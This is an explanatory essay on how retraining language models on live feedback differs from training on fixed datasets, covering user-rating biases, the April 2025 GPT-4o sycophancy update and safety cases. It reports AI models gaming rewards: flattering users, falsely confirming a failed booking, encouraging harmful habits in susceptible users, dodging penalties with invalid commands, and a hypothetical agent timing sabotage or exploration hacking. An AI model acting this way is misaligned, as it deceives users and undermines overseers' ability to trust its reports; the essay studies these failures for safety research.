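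According to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), most developers train a language model offline and then deploy it unchanged. But when a company uses ratings of one version to train the next, it creates the same feedback loop as continuous learning from live use, at a slower pace.

### Comparisons that carry no information

Training makes high-scoring responses more probable, so a policy's responses tend to become more alike. *DIVE* (2025), which studies models that train repeatedly on their own responses, warns that this loss of variety builds up from one round to the next. Labellers then compare responses that barely differ, so their choices are close to random.

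The three-length example shows how this affects the loss. Suppose the reward model has w = 1 and the policy writes only lengths 2 and 3. This time the comparisons include pairs of equal length, and people choose between those at random. Each batch has 5,000 comparisons. The last column gives the w from pooling each batch with 5,000 old comparisons between lengths 1 and 2.

| Share of responses with length 3 | Policy's true reward | Pairs of different lengths | Loss with w = 1 | w after refitting |
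|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 2,500 | 0.869 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 900 | 0.756 | 0.67 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99 | 0.700 | 0.95 |

The loss column describes the same reward model in every row. Its loss falls towards 0.693, the loss from a 50/50 prediction, as the policy gets worse. In the last row, only 99 pairs can reveal the error, and refitting barely changes w. A developer would see the problem sooner by tracking how many pairs differ noticeably than by tracking the average loss.

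Comparing new responses with old ones restores the information. If each response in the last row were paired with one from the starting policy, which writes lengths 1 and 2 equally often, about 2,475 of the 5,000 pairs would compare lengths 2 and 3. Bai and colleagues did something similar when they showed crowdworkers responses from several recent policies. Picking the most uncertain pair out of 16 responses, as Asghari and colleagues did, also helps if the 16 differ. *DIVE* recommends drawing more responses per question and reusing data from all earlier rounds.

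Useful prompts can also run out. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) notes that iterated DPO tends to stop improving after several rounds, whether the labels are human or automatic. One likely reason is that a model improving at maths solves a growing number of its training problems every time it tries, while it never solves the hardest ones. Neither kind of problem yields both a right and a wrong answer to compare. When the researchers split a large problem set into five parts and used a new part in each round, the model kept improving.

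Varied comparisons don't guarantee a good policy, though. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes an experiment with 50 rounds of training. In each round, the researchers sampled ten stretches of behaviour from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with older behaviour, then continued training the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly on the true reward. A lack of variety probably doesn't explain this, because the comparisons mixed old and new behaviour. A reward model can also go wrong by predicting people's choices from features that merely accompany good behaviour.

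### Ratings that users choose to give

Users of a product choose which responses to rate, whereas paid labellers judge whatever a developer sends them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the heart reactions that users of Meta's AI chatbot can add to messages, which appear on about 0.1% of them. The hearts are concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which users bond with the AI, and they often come at the end of a friendly chat.

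Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a user would give a message a heart, counting every message without one as a negative. Most of those negatives show only that the user did nothing. Suppose users give hearts to 1 in 100 goodbyes and 1 in 1,000 other messages. A reward model that predicts hearts perfectly will rate goodbyes ten times as highly, and a policy trained on it will produce more goodbyes. In their experiments, too much weight on hearts led to repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

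To counter this, the team also trained on paid judgements. Two other reward models, fitted to annotators' labels, scored helpfulness and safety. Their weights were 0.7 and 0.3, and the heart model's weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a test on randomly assigned users, with at least a million prompts for each version, heart-model weights of 0.1 and 0.3 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and 28% respectively. Helpfulness scores fell, more so at the higher weight, and safety scores fell by similar amounts at both. The paid judgements therefore limited the damage but did not prevent it. They were also the main protection for justified refusals, which the heart model sometimes penalised. Filtering the heart model's training data had done little to fix this.

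Nie and colleagues found four biases in user signals for Meta's characters:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model of thumbs-ups prefers long answers to questions.
- Thumbs-ups tend to come at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict ratings by recognising the use.
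- Reward models rely too much on the user's mood in earlier turns and too little on the latest reply.

A policy can exploit the first two directly, by writing longer answers or warmer goodbyes. The other two affect all possible replies at a given point in a conversation about equally, so they distort the choice between replies less. But a reward model can use them to predict ratings well without learning what makes a reply good.

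Meta therefore kept these signals out of reinforcement learning. It uses two of them, whether a user continues the chat and whether the user gives a thumbs-up, only to help select examples for supervised training. Paid annotators supply the main reward. The prompts still come from live use. In a test on users, training on prompts from the latest model's conversations gave 10.6% more engagement depth than using prompts from earlier versions. Meta limits each character to 3% of the sampled conversations so that popular ones don't dominate.

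### Version 12 of Meta's characters

Before each release, Meta measures how often its reward models prefer the new version's replies to the old version's. For version 12, this win rate reached 70.7% on conversations with users, while successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. On internal conversations, which come from vendors, researchers and content specialists, it was 43.7%. When Meta tested version 12 on users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%, and breadth, which measures how often users engaged at all, rose by only 0.05%.

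The internal conversations acted as a held-out check and correctly revealed a problem that did not show up in the user signals. Scores from the models that predict continued chats and thumbs-ups trended upwards from version 7 to version 12.

Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a sign of overoptimisation. They also keep win rates below 65%, with 60% as the ideal. The next three versions stayed within these limits, and engagement rose again. However, one failure is weak evidence for an exact threshold, and Meta also changed its annotation guidelines and data after version 12 to reduce emoji use. Comparing two sources of judgement is better justified than a fixed cap, which would also reject a version that really was much better.

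### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes that improved the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

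A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering one 2 points ahead. With 30% of the weight on user ratings, the honest answer leads by 0.1 points. With 35%, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, and a policy that maximises the total score will switch to it.

None of the offline evaluations that OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, so their good results did not reveal the problem. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. That test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a count of thumbs-ups cannot reveal a fault that users like. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

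In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. OpenAI also said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow behavioural problems to block a launch even when user tests look good. Neither account includes a training run without the thumbs signal, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy.

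### Behaviour aimed at a few users

Simulations had produced a more extreme version of this problem the year before. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to react badly when told about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

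In a therapy-style chat, the researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible, meaning that they approved when the model encouraged a harmful habit such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from details in the conversation and encouraged their harmful habits, but still gave other users sensible advice.

Average approval hides this behavior when few users are susceptible. In a simplified case, 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of encouragement, while the rest approve only of honest advice. Giving everyone honest advice gets 98% approval, giving everyone encouragement gets 2%, and tailoring the answer to each user gets 100%. The harmful, tailored policy therefore scores only two points above the honest one. The model trained with 2% susceptible users also showed no difference from the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

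Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training set, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats, but it improved the model's benchmark scores. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task it stopped the false confirmations, but the model began to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

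Paid annotators offer more protection because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its response. If 2% of annotators were susceptible, only 2% would approve of encouragement, and training would suppress it. The protection weakens when annotators chat with the model, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did, because the conversation reveals something about the judge. Williams and colleagues argued for this advantage but did not test it, and all their users were simulated. The GPT-4o update confirmed that live ratings can favour agreeable answers, but OpenAI did not report that the model singled out susceptible users.

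Newer methods learn from users' next messages instead of ratings. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares a model's original response with the one it would have written had it known the user's next message, and trains the model towards the second response. Training on logged conversations from a public dataset improved results on standard benchmarks without harming other abilities. However, benchmarks of this kind failed to detect the targeted behaviour in Williams and colleagues' experiments. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a user's reply may justify no lasting change, or a change only under certain conditions, and proposes limiting updates to those conditions. This should prevent one user's complaint from changing answers for everyone, but a model that learns different behaviour for different conditions can also more easily treat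 susceptible users differently.

### Responses that escape a label

A policy can also influence which of its responses receive a label. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on live use as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the system turns users' reactions into rewards. In tests on users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

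At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Suppose it succeeds at a hard task 30% of the time, and success earns +1 and failure −1. Attempting the task then earns −0.4 on average, while a discarded example earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

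Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor noticed that a smaller share of responses contained edits and changed the reward. Both fixes assign a value to cases that the training data had left out, which would also help with users who skip clarifying questions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make such tricks easier to catch, since people trying to get work done will not tolerate them for long. This is plausible for code, which eventually has to run, but much less so for flattery, which users may enjoy.

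### Judgements that depend on expectations

People may rate the same behaviour differently after seeing better or worse behaviour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a goal without crossing certain squares. Online participants rated each step from −50 for punishment to 50 for praise. For the first two rounds, each participant watched the dog perform badly, acceptably or well. In the third round, the dog took the same acceptable route for everyone, and the researchers compared ratings of its first step.

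| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24.0 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 |

The step earned praise after bad behaviour and punishment otherwise. The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function:

rating = value of this action − average value under the current policy

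Changes in user expectations can mislead a reward model fitted to pooled ratings. Suppose a policy's typical response improves in quality from 0 to 1 to 2 while users adjust their expectations to match. At each stage, the typical response earns a rating of about 0 because it is only as good as users expect. In the pooled data, typical responses of quality 0 and quality 2 would then have about the same rating.

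As a remedy, MacGlashan and colleagues proposed COACH, an algorithm that uses each rating to adjust the policy directly, without a reward model. This suits relative feedback, because subtracting the policy's average from every rating leaves the average update unchanged. They proved that the method converges to a local optimum and used it to train five behaviours on a small robot. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later showed that COACH can perform suboptimally under three kinds of feedback and proved that a modified version converges under all three. Both versions require a person to keep rating the current policy, which is rarely practical for language models.

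Comparisons are a more practical remedy. If a user subtracts the same expectation e from two responses of quality q_A and q_B, it cancels:

(q_A − e) − (q_B − e) = q_A − q_B

Thumbs and hearts, like OpenAI's early ratings from 1 to 10, rate one response at a time, so they lack this protection. Comparisons can still shift if people tire of a particular feature, such as emojis. The effect on thumbs ratings may be smaller than in the dog experiment, because its participants were deliberately teaching and most chatbot users are not.

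A fixed reference set can reveal drift in the judges. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, had their labellers keep comparing the same two sources of summaries. Han and colleagues held the prompts fixed and used their heart model to score ten versions of Meta's chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts from real users. This check rules out changes in the mix of prompts, but it cannot detect a change in people's taste, because the scoring model was frozen. None of the ten versions had trained directly on hearts, so the correlation might not hold for one that had.

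### Changing the people who judge

The steering described by performative prediction can also change the judges. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs auto-induced distributional shift. A news recommender can do this by driving away moderate readers or by making readers more interested in what it shows them. Either change may make clicks easier to predict. Reward models have the same incentive, because their loss can fall further when people agree more.

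Krueger and colleagues built a very small test of whether a learning method exploits its influence on its own feedback. A learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so the honest prediction is 0 for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first one exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number in every round adds about 0.25 to its average error but removes the first number's error of 1, so the total falls to about 1.25.

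Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent made the honest prediction, because each update treats the current data as given. Population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best, often produced a different prediction. Learners that happened to predict above 0.5 later had lower errors, so the method copied them.

In a simulated news service, population-based training also predicted clicks more accurately and changed readers' interests more. Krueger and colleagues had built the influence on readers into the simulation, so the result shows how a training method can amplify that influence but does not measure how strong it is in reality. They tried to remedy the problem by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's manipulation benefited the next. This worked in the small tests but failed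 in the news service.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested penalties for shifting users' preferences. The simulated users gradually developed tastes that the available content could satisfy more easily. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and others used reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement over ten steps. The penalised versions also had to choose items that users would have liked with their original tastes and with the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations. Higher numbers in the table mean more engagement.

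| Recommender | With the tastes it produced | With original tastes | With tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Long-term, trained on a user model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
| Long-term, penalised, trained on a user model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

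The long-term recommender earned the most engagement by changing its users so much that its choices had no value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that tastes can change for good reasons, so the penalty will block some harmless changes. They also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and real users' tastes may respond differently.

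### What a fixed dataset avoids

A dataset collected once keeps its variety as the policy narrows, but it can't gain the kinds of response that the starting policy never wrote.

A log of user feedback preserves the biases of users who choose what to rate. Heart reactions favour responses that say goodbye, whether a developer fits a reward model to the log once or every week, and thumbs ratings favour agreeable answers. Paid judgements of randomly sampled responses avoid this bias under either objective. Users' changing expectations are less of a problem if all the ratings concern one policy over a short period, but a log that covers several versions mixes ratings made against different expectations.

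A policy trained on fixed labels cannot change the people who gave them, but it can still learn to manipulate people if the data shows how they change. The recommenders in the last two rows of Carroll and colleagues' table had no contact with the simulated users during training. They were trained on a model of the users' behaviour fitted to 7,500 logged histories. The unpenalised recommender still shifted users' tastes when it was tested on them. The other avoided most of that shift by using a penalty calculated from the same logs.

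Krueger and colleagues describe offline training as a common but potentially brittle way to hide the incentive from a learner. If a company trains each version offline and keeps whichever gets the most engagement, its choices can act as a form of population-based training. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues call this kind of deployment "human-driven RL" in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022). They propose that developers keep a public record of the feedback they use, the measures they optimise and the conditions for reviewing those choices after release.

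## What can each objective guarantee about safety?

Paul Christiano made the main safety argument for the online objective in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). The argument holds only if people can still correct a system's mistakes after it makes them. Reviewing a system after release is useful only under the same condition. The argument for a fixed dataset is that people can examine the data, and the model trained on it, before anyone relies on either.

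### When single decisions matter little

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. If users start asking for something new, the system may answer badly at first, but it improves once it is trained on judgements of those answers. Distribution shift is then a temporary problem, and the developer doesn't have to foresee every difficult case.

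The formal version uses two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that one decision can change the expected outcome if the system behaves well from then on. The second, k, is the delay before training catches up, counted in decisions. Over T decisions, the system should fall short of a well-behaved one by no more than about

ρ × k × √T

To derive this, let U_t(y) be the expected outcome if the system outputs y at step t and behaves well at every later step. Call the system's actual output y_t and the well-behaved output y*_t. Since U_t(y_t) already assumes good behaviour from step t + 1 onwards, it equals U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}). The intermediate terms cancel, and the total shortfall is

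Σ [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)]

This is a form of regret, which online learning can limit. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on the shortfall per decision is ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows but may start out too large to be useful. If ρ is one dollar and k is 1,000, the bound after a million decisions is a dollar per decision, the same as getting every decision wrong. After 100 million decisions, it is 10 cents. The bound is uninformative until T exceeds k², so retraining ten times as often reduces the number of decisions needed to reach that point by a factor of 100.

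The proof requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, but Christiano expects something similar to hold. If training cannot find the best parameters, that also limits the well-behaved model in the comparison, provided that model is about as easy to find as a badly behaved one. This is plausible, but nobody has proved it, and showing that the two models are about equally easy to find is a large part of what a developer would need to do.

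### Judgements, delays and irreversible acts

The argument assumes that the training objective scores every decision correctly. Christiano states this assumption openly, because the essay is meant to isolate the problem of finding such an objective. The argument therefore doesn't show that RLHF with fresh labels is safe. People may choose responses that are bad for them, and a reward model can predict their choices well but still train a poor policy. Retraining more often fixes neither problem, and if labellers reward flattery, the policy will learn to flatter sooner.

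Many low-stakes decisions can still add up to a high risk. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days. Even there, AI could make things worse "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". New labels would not help, because each piece would look acceptable to the labeller.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is evidence against one reader's later argument that existing techniques had mostly solved the essay's low-stakes problem and that the remaining danger lies in deceptive systems that act abruptly. Most of the update's flattering answers were individually minor, and OpenAI could retrain the model at any time. But the company fixed the problem by withdrawing the update, and more thumbs-up ratings of the same kind would probably have made the flattery worse.

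Retraining also has to correct a fault before it does too much harm. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day, and a new fault affects 1% of them at a cost of a dollar each. The fault costs $10,000 if the developer corrects it after a day and $70,000 after a week. If the daily damage doubles each day, as it might with malicious code that spreads, a week costs $1.27 million. These figures assume that one round of retraining removes the fault, which it may not do if few of the new comparisons reveal it.

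Later training cannot restore a deleted database or reverse a fatal drug dose. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most methods with regret guarantees learn by trying every kind of behaviour, which assumes every mistake is recoverable. In their model, each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. They require total regret, not just average regret per decision, to go to zero.

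Their agent can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. They prove that, in general, an agent must either ask constantly or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough for ordinary online learning, and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, the agent can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments that the agent's actions change permanently.

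The mentor answers before the agent acts, whereas in RLHF a labeller usually judges a response that the policy has already produced. Judging afterwards is harmless during training, because nobody has acted on the response, but once the system is in use, a label on a catastrophic action comes too late to prevent it.

### What an average leaves out

An error rate of 0.1% over a million decisions means 1,000 errors. If each costs a dollar, the total is $1,000, which many businesses would accept. If even one is catastrophic, the same error rate is far too high. If every decision carried an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of making a million decisions without one would be about 1 in 10^434. To raise that chance to 99%, the risk per decision would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

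Neither objective can guarantee safety, because both are averages, and a huge error on a rare response may barely change an average. The online objective does weight errors by how likely the current policy is to produce each response, which is the right weighting, so a fault that has become common counts in full even if it was rare in the old data. But neither objective weights errors by severity. If 90% of labellers prefer a lively answer to a dull one, and 90% prefer safe medical advice to lethal advice, the Bradley-Terry loss treats the two comparisons identically.

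Collecting more labels is a slow way to rule out rare faults. If 60,000 randomly sampled responses contain no example of some fault, the developer can be 95% confident that the fault occurs in fewer than about 1 in 20,000 responses, which could still mean about 50 examples in a million responses.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes the same weakness in a self-driving car that learns to predict what human drivers do. A model can respond worse than another to rare hazards and still have a lower average loss because it predicts ordinary driving slightly better. Suppose hazards arise once in 100,000 moments and the model assigns a 50% probability to hitting them. This adds 0.69 nats to the loss at those moments but only 0.000007 nats to the average, so an improvement of 0.00001 nats on ordinary driving would outweigh it.

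One way to address this is to replace the single average loss with many requirements, each with its own loss, data and acceptable threshold. A model gets no credit for doing better than a threshold, so a self-driving model cannot make up for collisions by driving smoothly. A developer could apply this to reward models by setting a separate accuracy threshold for comparisons that involve dangerous requests.

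Checking whether a model also meets requirements it was not trained on takes a lot of data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's simplest method needs about 3,500 new requirements and 70,000 examples to estimate the difference in performance between the old and new requirements to within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. They also acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture what people want remains an open problem. Each requirement is still an average over its own examples.

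### A safety case that relies on continual training

A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the company, for example by producing false results. The agent learns through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a simulated human judge decides who wins.

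The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive a research paper and reset the datacentre. The safety case makes four claims:

- Training has taught the agent to debate well.
- An agent that debates well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
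- Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The third claim applies Christiano's argument. Developers continue to use debate during deployment to evaluate every answer and action, and they retrain the agent at regular intervals with the same reward function as before. They check the finished paper more strictly, using it only if it passes several debates in a row.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose it takes five in a run of 1,000 actions, and the error rate is 0.1%, which averages one bad action per run. If errors are independent, about 0.4% of runs will contain five or more. But an agent that chose when to misbehave could keep the same average by taking five bad actions in every fifth run and none in the others. The case therefore needs evidence about how errors cluster as well as how often they occur. Buhl and colleagues reset the datacentre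 partly to stop the agent coordinating its errors across runs.

The sketch also assumes that the judge has no large systematic errors. Random mistakes should average out over training, but the agent could learn to exploit a consistent bias. Human judgements must therefore be good enough, and the simulated judge must reproduce them accurately. Reproducing them accurately is the usual reward model problem, and training the agent on its newest answers doesn't keep the judge accurate on arguments unlike those the judge learned from.

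Another assumption is that the agent explores enough not to pass up large rewards. Training can reinforce only behaviour that the agent tries, so an agent could keep a bad habit by never trying the better alternative. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that it isn't happening, but say that nobody yet knows how to get it. Continued training could also make the agent more capable, so that sabotage takes fewer bad actions than developers had calculated.

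They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. It also fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors could do great harm before the system is retrained. They expect the most dangerous superhuman systems to be in such settings, and see more promise in using early, carefully confined systems for safety research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for paying too little attention to a system's whole life cycle. The debate sketch does better than most because two of its four claims concern what happens after deployment.

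### Testing something that stays the same

A fixed dataset lets a developer search for mislabelled comparisons, remove a careless labeller's work and refit the reward model before any policy trains on it. If each version of the data is numbered, an outside auditor can also repeat the fit. Such checks were much harder when OpenAI collected labels continuously in 2019. Collecting fresh labels in batches keeps most of these advantages, because each batch is fixed once complete.

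Testing before release also requires the policy to stay fixed, whichever objective trained its reward model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, show how informative such tests can be. The OpenAI team took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the team compared these counts with those after release.

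The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It predicted 1.7 cases of a form of reward hacking per 100,000, but the rate in use was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so using older conversations added fairly little error. However, for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better overall than assuming nothing would change, and the team still relies on stress tests for very rare failures.

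A forecast like this applies to one version of a model, and the test results behind it may no longer hold after further training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that small open models can lose safety behaviour even when the new training data is harmless. In *SafeAnchor* (2026), adapting Llama-2-7B-Chat to one subject after another with a standard method cut its safety score by 47.8 points, from about 91. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) trained a similar model to avoid toxic language, then bias, then harmful requests, and found no strategy that kept all the earlier improvements while adding new ones.

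These experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024, and most of the new training was on other tasks instead of fresh human preferences, so they don't show how often an RLHF update would cause such a loss. Some methods partly prevent it. *SafeAnchor*'s method kept 93% of the original safety score, and *Unforgotten Safety* got its best results from storing and reusing earlier examples. A developer who updates a model every week would still need to repeat the safety tests each time.

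### Systems that keep learning under EU law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure, to be accurate and robust throughout their lifecycle. If a system continues to learn after sale, its developer must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loops.

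These rules do not apply yet. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the passage on feedback loops. Most systems on the market before these dates will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

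A high-risk system also has to pass an assessment before sale, and Article 43 requires a new one after any substantial modification. Under Recital 128, learning after sale doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. A provider could probably specify how often it will collect labels and retrain, along with limits on accuracy and bias, but specifying what the system will learn would be much harder.

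CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, argues that online learning stays within this exception only while its effects remain inside the limits of the original risk assessment. It lists further training on new human feedback among the changes that could alter a system's risks. It also gives the example of an employer regularly retraining a recruitment tool on the past year's applications, which may slightly change how well the tool works for different demographic groups. CERRE asks regulators to clarify when such routine retraining becomes a substantial modification.
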